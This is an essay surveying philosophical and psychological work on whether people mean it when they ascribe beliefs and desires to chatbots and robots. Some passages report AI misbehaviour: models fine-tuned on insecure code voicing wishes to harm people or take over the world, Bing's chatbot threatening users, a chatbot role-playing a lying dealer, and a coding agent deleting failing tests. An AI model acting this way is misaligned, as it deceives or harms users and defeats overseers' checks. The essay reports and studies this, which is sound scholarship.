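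In a more alarming case, researchers trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. According to Marks and colleagues, the models also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, which nobody had wanted them to do. A defender of Searle's view could say that the models borrowed these aims from the people who wrote their training text. They may well have, but "borrowed" then means only that the aims came from somewhere, and people also pick up aims from what they read and hear.

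Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies chatbots agency for a different reason. When a person asserts or promises something, other people can ask for her reasons and hold her to what she said. With a chatbot, people alone decide whether the output is correct and answer for the consequences of acting on it. Fenoglio concludes that attributing agency to a language model is a category mistake, however capable the model becomes. On this view, no behaviour could show that a model has agency, because agency depends on a speaker's standing among other speakers, which is not an ability that a test could detect.

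This makes the argument hard to refute but limits what it can show. A dog can't answer for its commitments, but we still think it wants its dinner. Fenoglio gives a good reason to deny that chatbots make promises in the full sense, but much less reason to deny that they have goals. The point about promises is still useful, because a customer who is offered a refund by a shop's chatbot needs to know whether the shop will honour it, not whether the chatbot was sincere.

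### A signal that misfires

The impression that a chatbot has a mind may have more to do with how our brains work than with the chatbot. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) argues that throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive communication came only from living beings that had to keep themselves alive, could be harmed and persisted through time. Our brains therefore treat such communication as a sign of an agent. Chatbots are the first things to communicate this way without being alive, so the sign misleads us.

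Macrine doesn't think this makes people irrational, because the inference was good until very recently. The hypothesis also predicts that people's responses will depend on how humanlike a system's signals are, whatever they believe about the system. Macrine therefore expects more from changing the design of chatbots than from educating users. Freire and colleagues describe a similar tendency, which they call linguistic pareidolia by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

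If Macrine is right, our strong sense that somebody is there is poor evidence that somebody is, since we would have it either way. That doesn't show the attribution is false. We could once infer from fluent speech that the speaker was alive, could be hurt, and had beliefs and desires. A chatbot isn't alive, but it takes a further argument to show that it has no beliefs. To find out whether it has any, we have to look at its behaviour and internal workings.

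### What the sceptics get right

These replies don't justify applying every mental term to chatbots. Grzankowski and colleagues accept, for example, that training on human descriptions of experience could fully explain why a chatbot describes experiences of its own.

The replies also give little support for attributing what Shevlin calls deep states to chatbots. He explains the idea with aphantasia, a condition affecting perhaps 4 per cent of people, who report little or no mental imagery. They can still solve problems that most of us solve by picturing an object and rotating it, though they tend to be slower and more accurate. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. So a chatbot that solved the same problems would not thereby show that it had mental imagery, and details of its internal workings could count against the claim that it did.

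Shevlin treats intention as shallow, like belief, but intention is a harder case because intending to do something often involves settling on it and sticking to it. A chatbot can talk as if it had settled on something when it hasn't.

### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) shows this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would choose an object and remember it, but the chatbot makes up each answer as it goes, keeping it consistent with the earlier ones. If the person gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the person then has it generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have been thinking of both.

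Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could avoid this by recording its choice somewhere the player can't see. Many current models could record it in their reasoning text, so "I've thought of something" may be true more often now than it was in 2023. The game still shows why we can't assume such a statement is true.

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's personality works much like the secret object in a game of twenty questions where the person answering hasn't chosen one. Before the user types anything, the model receives a hidden text that describes an assistant and may include some sample dialogue, laid out like a play. The model then continues the script as somebody fitting that description would. Many characters are consistent with the script so far, and the model doesn't commit to one of them. Each new line rules some out, as each answer rules out objects in the game.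 They call the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. They think the simulator has no beliefs or goals, though a simulacrum can appear to have them.

The role-play view explains some otherwise baffling behaviour. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told one that it was in love with him. On this view, the chatbot had no true self to reveal. The conversations had steered the model toward playing rejected lovers and computers that turn on their makers, which are common characters in novels and films. Users can do this without meaning to, because everything they type becomes part of the text the model continues.

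The view also keeps some useful distinctions that we might expect it to lose. When a person tells us something false, she may be making it up, may sincerely believe it, or may be lying. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chatbot literally believes or intends anything, but they think we can still tell apart three corresponding kinds of behaviour:

- If the chatbot is making something up, its answer will vary widely when we generate it again and again.
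- If it is playing an honest character but has false information, it will keep giving much the same answer. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would keep naming France as champions.
- If it is playing a liar, its answer may also be stable, but it should change with what the listener knows.

Their example of the liar is a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so an investigator who played both buyers could catch it lying. The investigator is in effect taking the intentional stance, predicting the answers from what the dealer wants and what it thinks each buyer knows. The prediction works equally well whether we attribute those states to a character or to the chatbot.

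Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. They warned that post-training might blur the line between the simulator and its characters, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot today uses one that has been heavily post-trained.

### A trained character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that the idea survives this further training. In their view, a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters during pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

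Marks and colleagues use this to explain why models trained to write insecure code began to behave maliciously in other ways. Somebody who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training made the assistant more like a malicious person in general. If that's right, the effect should disappear when the same code no longer suggests malice. When researchers changed the training requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code, the broader malice did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully.

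One team also looked inside a version of GPT-4o that had turned malicious in this way and found a pattern of internal activity that largely controlled the change. The misbehaviour got worse when they strengthened the pattern and lessened when they weakened it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The model therefore seems to have reused a kind of character it had already learned, which partly answers the worry about further training.

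In a short account of the theory, Anthropic adds that training produces humanlike behaviour by default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. Marks and colleagues give the example of Claude, the company's chatbot, referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. They describe Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character for the model to draw on. They are unsure how completely the theory explains what chatbots do, and expect that much heavier post-training could make it less accurate.

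### What people do with a depiction

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) ask why people who know that a robot is a machine still treat it as somebody. They propose that people see the robot as a depiction of a social agent, as they would a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. In their account, people perceive the machinery, interpret it as depicting a character, and pretend to interact with that character. With a chatbot, the corresponding steps would be seeing text on a screen, reading it as an assistant's lines, and imagining the assistant.

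In this account, people also recognise that a robot's designers, makers or owners are responsible for it. A hotel guest could be offended by a rude robot receptionist and still take her complaint to the manager. This fits with Fenoglio's point about accountability, and it lets people use mental language freely without losing track of who is responsible for the machine.

Other researchers have objected that people interacting with a robot often treat it as a real agent, and that ordinary habits of conversation could explain this without any pretence. The comparison with a dummy also fits chatbots badly in one respect, since nobody decides what a chatbot says the way a ventriloquist decides what the dummy says. Even if every user were pretending, that wouldn't show whether the system producing the words had goals.

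### The chat game

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) attributes a great many beliefs to chatbots but only one basic desire. He chose Dennett's account of belief because it is generous to machines, and he asks how much we can attribute to them even on that account.

Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac, and it told him that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, it said no, and it said that the bride had been in Berdychiv too. It also recommended Berdychiv to an imaginary Sally who wanted to visit the town where Balzac had married. Frankish thinks that we could predict these answers only by attributing to the chatbot the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial, it said that Balzac had married in Paris, and Frankish accepts that no set of beliefs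 would make sense of some of its answers. Still, he thinks that attributing beliefs works often enough to justify crediting the chatbot with millions of them.

People tell each other things because they need each other's help, and a chatbot has no needs that informing or warning somebody could meet. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for fun or to pass the time. The only desire we have to attribute to the computer is to play chess. For a chatbot, it is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively. Roughly, the replies should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view, a chatbot that tells us to see a doctor is making a good move in the chat game rather than giving us advice.

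Frankish argues that treating a chatbot as wanting to predict the next word would be useless for predicting its replies, because we would have to attribute to it detailed beliefs about which word follows which. If we treat it as playing the chat game, we can work out the general drift of a reply from its subject. We can't explain away human desires in the same way, because people do much more than talk, and we need many different desires to make sense of their words alongside a lifetime of other behaviour.

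A lack of needs doesn't by itself rule out a desire to inform, because Frankish grants a desire to a chess computer, which has no needs either. His case depends on the claim that the simpler description, that a chatbot is playing the chat game, predicts just as much. That may be true of a chatbot that only talks. A person who wanted to warn us about a gas leak would keep trying after we changed the subject, and would try another way of reaching us if we left, whereas a player of the chat game would follow us to the new subject.

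Coding agents, unlike chatbots, do more than talk. When an agent edits a file, runs the tests and tries again, we can't predict much of what it will do next from a desire to make appropriate conversation. By Frankish's own standard, we should attribute whatever further goals we need to predict its actions. His account seems about right for the chatbots of 2023, but it seems to attribute too few goals to many of today's agents.

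### Two problems for the character view

One of Shevlin's two objections to treating chatbots as mere role-players is about users. Readers can easily remember that a character in a novel isn't real, but companies build companion apps such as Replika to make users forget that the chatbot's character isn't real either. The apps refer to themselves as "I", use emotional language and encourage users to form a relationship with them. A user who wants to stay detached has to keep suppressing social reactions that the product is designed to provoke.

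This is a good reason not to make users responsible for staying detached, but it doesn't show that the character view is false. A film can make us cry even though its characters aren't real. Developers could also design products that don't work against the user, as Macrine recommends, though this may be harder than it sounds. Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train a chatbot to deny having emotions, the model may learn that the assistant is a character who hides them.

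The other, more fundamental objection is that we can predict what a fictional character will do because an author or actor with real intentions is behind it. An actor makes Hamlet sound angry because she means to. If nothing behind the chatbot's character has intentions, we need another explanation for why treating the character as an agent works so well.

One answer is that the people who wrote the training text had intentions, and the model combines the patterns they left. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a game in which the Surrealists took turns adding to a story or drawing while seeing only part of what came before. The result often made sense, though nobody had planned it. He thinks the comparison fits base models, which drift from one voice to another. It fits current assistants less well, because they keep a steady personality, take in new information and work on tasks with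 other agents.

Frankish's account suggests another answer, that there is a player behind the part whose only intention is to play. This incorporates Shevlin's point that role-play needs a role-player, but attributes only a very limited mind to that player.

Marks and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which the model is like an operating system running a simulation and the assistant is like a person inside it. The assistant's goals explain what it does, and the system no more manipulates the assistant than the laws of physics manipulate us. At the other extreme is a view in which the model has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. They think the evidence so far doesn't settle the matter, and two of their observations support different conclusions.

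When Claude Opus 4.6 received the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. This looks like the behavior of a text predictor with no character to play, and it is evidence against a hidden agent with steady goals of its own.

The other observation came from an unfinished message given to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a user was tossing a coin to decide the chatbot's next task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its base model showed no such preference and typically gave the two results about equal odds across many versions of the test. The model was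 completing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had influenced text outside the assistant's own lines. This suggests that the character and the system aren't as separate as the role-play view requires, though it doesn't prove that there is an agent behind the character.

The separation matters even less once the chatbot can act, because a person who loses her savings to it is harmed whether or not it was playing a character. Shanahan and colleagues admit that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot when the system can send emails or move money. If the character's goals reliably predict what the system will do, an interpretationist will say that the system has those goals, and the role-play view makes no further prediction that would prove this wrong. The role-play view is more convincing when a chatbot claims to have a body or changes personality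 halfway through a conversation, because playing a part explains this behaviour and a single set of beliefs and desires does not.

The table compares what we would expect of chatbots under the two sceptical views and under the view that they have beliefs and desires. Not everyone who holds one of these views would accept every entry.

| Question | The attributions are errors | The words fit only a character | Chatbots have beliefs and desires |
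|---|---|---|---|
| Do people mean it? | They react as if they do, even when they know better | Mostly they are pretending, though products can wear the pretence down | Many do, and some of them are right |
| Do their expectations come true? | Only where surface patterns happen to support them | Yes, until the conversation changes the character | Yes, more often than simpler descriptions would allow |
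| Can anyone establish an intention? | Only that of a maker or user | Yes, but it is the character's | Yes, from consistent behaviour in varied situations |
| Are self-reports evidence? | No, they echo the training text | Yes, about the character but not the system | Sometimes, if behaviour bears them out |

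## Do people mean it when they say a machine wants something?

People assume that an artefact is for whatever somebody designed it to do. They don't wonder whether a corkscrew would rather do something other than open bottles. If they thought about chatbots in the same way, "it wants to help" could only be a loose way of saying "it is for helping".

### What a thing is for

In 1996 the psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that we class an artefact by what we think its maker intended. On this account, a chair is something successfully made to be a chair, so a stopped clock is still a clock, and a crate doesn't become a chair when someone sits on it. Shape and use still matter, but mainly as evidence of what the maker intended.

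The developmental psychologists Deborah Kelemen and Susan Carey have studied how children come to think this way. In an experiment by Carey and Adee Matan, children and adults heard about objects made for one purpose and used for another, such as an object that one person made for brewing tea and another person used for watering flowers. Adults and six-year-olds mostly went by the original purpose and called it a teapot. Four-year-olds were much less consistent, so children seem to take a few years to learn that the maker's intention determines what an object is.

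Searle's claim that a machine's aims are really people's aims is therefore close to how people ordinarily think about teapots. But people often depart from this view, and they did so with things much simpler than chatbots.

### Triangles, ELIZA and a robot in a closet

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a small circle move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in purely geometric terms. The rest described the shapes as living things, usually people. In a typical story, the big triangle bullied the small one and chased the circle.

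Presumably none of these students thought triangles have minds, any more than people who watch Donald Duck think he has one. They used mental words because of how the shapes moved, and because "the triangle chased the circle" summarizes the film much better than a list of positions.

It's harder to say what people believed about ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by picking out a keyword and turning the user's statement into a question. Weizenbaum reported that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few lines with it. He took this and similar episodes as signs that brief exposure to a simple program could cause delusions in normal people. That conclusion seems too strong, since she may have typed something personal that she didn't want her employer to read.

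Later experiments were better controlled, but it was still unclear what the participants believed. In one, described by Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings when they entered them on the same computer than when they used a computer in another room or a paper questionnaire. They were being polite to it, though few of them would have said that it had feelings to hurt. One common explanation is that people apply social rules out of habit, without considering what they are dealing with. Bhatti and Robert, in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, therefore ask researchers to separate mindless from mindful anthropomorphism and to measure each. Politeness to a computer is probably the mindless kind, so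 it is weak evidence of what people would say on reflection.

In a 2012 study, Peter Kahn and colleagues asked children to reflect on what they thought of a robot. Ninety children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. An adult then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of being in there. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be their friend. Most also thought it deserved fair treatment. But they generally accepted that people could buy and sell it, and they didn't think it should have a vote or be paid for its work. The 15-year-olds credited it with less than the younger children did.

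These children seem to have meant much of what they said, because the game was over and the interviewer was asking serious questions. However, they thought that someone could own Robovie as well as that it had feelings, so they hadn't reclassified it from an artefact to a person. The result is also a poor guide to how children would view a robot working alone, since people were supplying Robovie's side of the conversation, including its expressions of fear.

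### Choosing between two explanations

Marchesi and colleagues tried to measure how readily adults explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms by showing 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories about a humanoid robot called iCub, each told in three photographs. Each story had a slider below it, with a mental explanation at one end and a mechanical one at the other. In one story, which the philosopher Datteri (2026) discusses in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, iCub is playing cards and leans over while its opponent looks away. The two explanations were that iCub was trying to cheat and that it had lost its balance for a moment.

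The slider ran from 0, for a wholly mechanical explanation, to 100, for a wholly mental one, and started at 50. The average answer was 40.73, so people leaned towards mechanical explanations but chose many mental ones. Averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16.

Even when the average answer was near the middle of the scale, the spread of the answers suggests that people were not simply unsure. One story averaged 50.28 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 41.71. The standard deviation would have been close to zero if everybody had left the slider near the middle, and about 29 if the answers had fallen evenly along the scale. A figure of nearly 42 means that most people went towards one end or the other and disagreed about which. Marchesi and colleagues suggest that this is because we have plenty of words for mindless things and for minds, but few for anything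 in between.

Most people also mixed mental and mechanical explanations. Among the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 62 had an average score below 50 and 27 had one above it. Even those 27 averaged only 58.27, so they must have chosen mechanical explanations fairly often. This doesn't show that their mental explanations were figurative, because people have minds and we still explain some of what they do mechanically, such as losing their balance.

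The 34 stories don't all measure the same thing. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave them to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 with the most consistent results. These fell into two groups. The stories in which iCub was with a human averaged 50.78, and those in which it was alone averaged 30.62. In the earlier data, the 13 stories with people in them also averaged higher, at about 50, compared with about 35 for the other 21.

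One explanation is that a robot looks more like an agent when it responds to somebody. This fits an experiment, described by Datteri, in which Kazunori Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's three stances to people and let them choose one for a motorised wheelchair. People preferred the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted to what was happening rather than repeating a fixed movement. Alternatively, the mental explanations may simply have made better stories when there was a second character. If responsiveness is the reason, we should expect people to use a lot of mental language about chatbots, which do almost nothing except respond to people.

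Spatola and colleagues also found that people who enjoy hard thinking chose mental explanations slightly more often, with correlations of 0.22 for the stories with a human and 0.26 for the others. They had predicted the opposite, because working out a mechanical explanation takes more effort. The correlations are weak, but they count against the idea that people talk about robots' minds only when they aren't concentrating.

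### This robot and robots in general

People's answers also depend on whether the question is about one machine or about machines in general. In *How people anthropomorphize robots* (2008), Fussell, Kiesler and colleagues showed people a photograph of an interviewer and transcripts of a health interview. The interviewer was a robot or a human, and was either polite or rude. Participants summarised the interview in their own words and marked adjectives as true or false of the interviewer. They then answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings.

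Fussell and colleagues found plenty of anthropomorphism in the summaries and adjectives, but very little in the survey. The natural interpretation is that people who call a robot rude are describing how it behaved, and will deny that it has a mind if asked. People can use "rude" this way because the word also applies to things without minds, such as letters. However, people who had read about the robot interviewer also tended to anthropomorphize robots somewhat more in the survey than people who had read about the human. A few pages of transcript shouldn't have affected their general opinion of robots if their words had been purely a manner of speaking.

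Thellman and Ziemke distrust direct questions because of gaps like this one. Still, the survey probably better reflects what people would defend in an argument, while the description may better reflect what guides them when they deal with the machine.

### What a mental word leaves out

Datteri thinks these studies measure only half of the intentional stance. They record whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether people also assume it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

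His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on. Two people watch it turn towards the kitchen, and both say it wants to recharge and believes the charger is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever makes sense given that belief and desire. The other thinks it follows a fixed rule: whenever it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the charger is. They would give the same answers on a questionnaire, but if somebody has shut the nearest kitchen door and left another one open, the first person should expect the vacuum cleaner to go round, while the second may expect it to keep bumping into the closed door.

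Datteri suggests calling the second person's outlook a mentalistic design stance, because it combines mental states with the workings of a mechanism. He thinks ordinary people may well take this stance towards robots, though nobody has yet tested that. It also seems a plausible description of how many people think about chatbots. A user who asks about a bank, meaning the financial kind, can say that the chatbot "thinks I'm asking about the river" and expect it to keep talking about rivers until she types something different.

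He also doubts that the mechanical explanations are always free of mental content. In another iCub story, a girl points at a ball and the robot hands it to her. The mental explanation is that iCub understood that she wanted the ball, and the mechanical one is that it tracked her hand movements. But to track something, a robot needs an internal state that represents the thing's location, which is rather like a belief. Marchesi and colleagues had found a version of this problem before the study, when they asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle, and the team rewrote 15 of the pairs.

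People may also choose answers that don't match their beliefs. Someone who chooses "trying to cheat" may believe that iCub wanted to cheat, or may only find this a useful way to make sense of the pictures. Someone else may avoid that answer for fear that the experimenter will laugh at her. Datteri doesn't think this matters for most of the purposes researchers have used the questionnaire for, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether people mean what they say.

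His main objection is right about the scores. They are evidence about attribution, and researchers shouldn't present them as evidence that people take the intentional stance in Dennett's sense. But the objection doesn't show that the attributions are figurative, because someone could literally believe that a robot has desires and acts on them stupidly.

György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a ball that travelled to a target by a curved path. For some infants, an obstacle blocked the direct route, while for the others it stood behind the ball, so the detour was pointless. The researchers then removed the obstacle for both groups. Infants who had seen the ball go around the obstacle showed more surprise when it took the curved path again than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They apparently expected the ball to take the most efficient route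 to its goal.

Datteri asks whether researchers could adapt this test to robots. Researchers could also adapt it to chatbots by changing the situation after people have described what a chatbot wants, then asking them what they think it will do. Their answers would show whether they use what they said the chatbot wants to predict its behavior.

### What people ascribe to chatbots

Much of the survey evidence about chatbots concerns consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States, and about two-thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). People who used such tools more often were more likely to say so, as Live Science reported in *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

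The two-thirds figure includes everyone who allowed some possibility of consciousness, even if they were far from convinced. Live Science adds that the participants didn't understand consciousness as a psychologist or neuroscientist would. The link with frequent use is also hard to interpret, because using a chatbot may persuade people that it has experiences, or people who already think so may enjoy using it more. Someone can also think that a chatbot might be conscious without thinking that it wants anything in particular.

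Surveys that cover a range of mental abilities are more helpful here. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish attributing experience, such as emotions, from attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about what people put in each category, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*.

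Chen and colleagues asked 470 American adults without expertise in AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities. According to the earlier report of the experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), the question was how capable the models were of each one, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The researchers then sorted the capacities statistically by which ones people rated alike, and found three groups, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological. The cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, the emotional ones 1.75 and the physiological ones, such as hunger, 1.12.

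Knowing, remembering and reasoning fell into the cognitive group, while having intentions, beliefs and thoughts fell into the emotional group, along with free will and self-awareness. So people were fairly willing to say that a language model knows things but quite unwilling to say that it believes anything.

Many philosophers would find this odd, because they think that anyone who knows something also believes it. It makes sense if people use the two words differently about machines. When we say the bank's computer knows our address, we mean that it has the address and can use it. Saying it believes we live there sounds as if it has formed an opinion. People may mean "knows" literally, but in an undemanding sense, and be reluctant to use "believes" and "intends" because those words suggest a point of view. If so, most people would reject Shevlin's classification of belief and intention as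 shallow states, at least when answering a questionnaire.

### Machine, tool or companion

Before participants answered, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as tools with many uses, and the third as companions. The companion video compared talking to a language model to talking to a close friend who cares about you. All three videos had the same narrator and animation style, and shared much of the script.

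| Group of capacities | Companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. Some participants may just have been repeating what they had heard, so the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and the overall effect remained. They repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, and found the effect again.

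By contrast, neither the machine video nor the tool video lowered the ratings. People who had watched no video gave much the same answers as those who had just heard that a language model is a program for predicting words. The simplest explanation is that most of them already thought of language models as something like machines or tools, which fits the folk theory of artefacts rather well.

A five-minute video can change people's opinions about chatbots, but the change is too small to show that those opinions are flimsy. It was half a point on a seven-point scale, and the companion group still rated the emotional capacities near the bottom. More worryingly, people who had watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47), although the videos described language models in very different ways. A person's confidence that a chatbot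 does or doesn't have intentions is therefore weak evidence that the opinion is well founded.

In the second experiment, participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Only a quarter of Theta's answers were both correct and free of contradictions. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who worked with Theta before rating language models gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them first, but similar emotional ratings. Apparently people think a machine that contradicts itself is less intelligent, but don't take its mistakes as evidence about whether it has intentions. Participants accepted Theta's answers about equally often overall whichever video they had watched, so the higher ratings after the companion video may not have influenced their behavior much.

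Experience with chatbots seems to have mixed effects. Frequent users in Colombatto and Fleming's survey ascribed more consciousness, whereas working with Theta lowered people's opinion of language models' intelligence. These findings are compatible, because they concern different capacities and the researchers designed Theta to be unreliable, but they make it hard to predict whether people will ascribe more to chatbots as they get used to them. Between November 2024 and August 2025, when the systems were improving quickly, the average for the five cognitive capacities measured in both experiments fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while the average for the five emotional ones, including intentions and beliefs, hardly changed (2.14 and 2.19).

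### When a chatbot makes a joke

Researchers can ask people what they think in a questionnaire, but they can also look at how people interpret a particular remark. Irony is a good test because the listener has to decide whether the speaker meant the words literally. Rao and colleagues had 59 Mandarin speakers read short written dialogues. In one, somebody says that she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You eat so healthily!" All the participants read the same replies, but half thought another person had written them and half thought an AI companion had.

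Afterwards the participants reread the dialogues and said why a reply didn't fit what came before it. The group who thought they were reading a person's replies chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times. The AI group, which had one member fewer, chose irony 634 times and misunderstanding 455 times. So irony was still the most common explanation for the AI's replies, but people were much more willing to think the AI had misunderstood. When they thought the AI was being ironic, they were about as likely as the other group to call the irony sarcastic rather than humorous.

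The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Ironic replies produced a larger response than literal ones in both groups, but the difference was smaller for the AI. Between 150 and 300 milliseconds after the key word, the difference was 0.21 microvolts for the AI and 0.50 for the human. Between 450 and 900 milliseconds, when readers are thought to work out a non-literal meaning, it was 0.35 for the AI and 0.62 for the human. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a partial intentional stance towards AI.

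The behavioural result is clear, but "partial intentional stance" is a questionable name for it. Participants who thought the AI had misunderstood were also explaining its reply by a mental state, in this case a false belief about what the woman ate. They were taking the intentional stance just as much as participants who thought the AI was joking, but they didn't ascribe an intention to be ironic. The study therefore shows that people expect less wit and more confusion from an AI, which may be a sensible expectation rather than a reluctance to ascribe mental states.

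The brain responses are even harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues take the weaker response to the AI's irony as a sign that people were putting less effort into finding an intention behind it. But within the AI group, the response was also weaker among people who considered AI more sincere or more trustworthy, and Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that those people found the irony easier to understand. Both interpretations could be right, but if so, we can't tell from a weak response alone whether somebody ascribed an intention. The participants were also reading scripts, and they might respond differently to a chatbot that joked with them about their own lives.

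### Literal, figurative or undecided

Most speakers probably mean it literally when they say a machine "knows the capital of Peru." They still say so when a researcher asks them directly, and they use "knows" in a sense that a machine can easily satisfy. But people on average rate chatbots low for intentions, even just after watching a video that calls them companions, so most speakers would probably take back "it wants" or "it intends" if pressed.

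A minority of people may still mean it when they say a machine wants something. An average of 2 on a scale that starts at 1 could come from nearly everyone answering 1 or 2, or from most people answering 1 and a few answering 6 or 7. Averages also can't show how people feel about a chatbot they have talked to every evening for a year, and most of Chen and colleagues' participants knew ChatGPT only slightly, if at all.

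Taking a word back doesn't always mean that it was a figure of speech. An engineer who says that a lift "thinks the door is open" may mean that the door sensor is giving the wrong reading. Someone playing with a child may be pretending, as Clark and Fischer propose that people do with robots in general. But many speakers are probably doing neither. A man might mutter that a chatbot doesn't want to answer him without ever having considered whether a chatbot can want things. If a psychologist asks him, he will have to decide on the spot.

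This would explain why the results depend so much on how researchers ask. People can describe one robot as if it had attitudes and deny that robots have any, because they haven't compared the two thoughts. A short video can change their answers because they had no firm opinion to begin with. It also suggests that much everyday talk is better described as undecided than as literal or figurative, though people readily pick a side when offered two, so their indecision doesn't show up as answers in the middle of a scale.

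A person may have no view about whether a chatbot can want things and still have definite expectations about what it will do. Someone who says that a coding agent "wants the tests to pass" may expect it to fix the program, and be surprised when it deletes the failing tests.

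## Do people's expectations of machines come true?

To find out how often a machine surprises people, researchers have to record what people expect it to do, watch what it does, and compare the two. They can't find this out by asking people what the machine wants.

Thellman and Ziemke add that the predictions must come from the particular mental states people attributed to the machine. Suppose a robot watches somebody put a ball in a basket, and we correctly predict that it will point to that basket when asked for the ball. We may have worked out what the robot believes, or we may simply have known where the ball was. We can tell which only if someone moves the ball without the robot noticing. Thellman and Ziemke therefore recommend giving adults a version of the test with Sally and her marble. Adults already understand that beliefs can be false, so the test would measure whether they attribute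 the right beliefs to this particular machine.

People's expectations of a machine can be right in one respect and wrong in another. A programmer may know exactly which files a coding agent has read, but overestimate its ability to find the bug and not realize that it is about to delete the tests. Researchers therefore need to test her expectations about its knowledge, ability and intentions separately. Expectations about intentions are the hardest to test, because researchers first need a way to establish what the agent intended.

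### What a robot can see

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested what people expect a robot to know. They showed 60 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two baskets in front of it. An experimenter put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye-tracker recorded whether viewers glanced at one of the robot's arms before it moved, which the researchers counted as a prediction. This let them avoid asking about the robot's beliefs, which might have led people to think it had some.

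In a practice trial, 20 of 22 glances went to the correct arm, so viewers expected the robot to see the ball and answer sensibly. Half of them then saw a video with a blackout curtain, and 11 of their 13 glances went to the arm on the side where the ball had been. This suggests they thought the robot, like them, could not see through the curtain. The other half saw a transparent shower curtain. If they had again assumed the robot had human-like sight, they should have expected it to notice that the ball had moved, but only 6 of 10 glances went to the ball's new side. That is no better than chance, though with ten glances the researchers could have detected only a very strong tendency.

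The viewers then watched the robot do the opposite of what a person would do. It pointed to the right basket from behind the blackout curtain, and to the wrong one from behind the transparent curtain. Only 26 per cent of the viewers' first predictions were correct. Accuracy rose to 64 per cent on the second trial, after they had watched the robot once, and was 73, 75 and 69 per cent on the next three.

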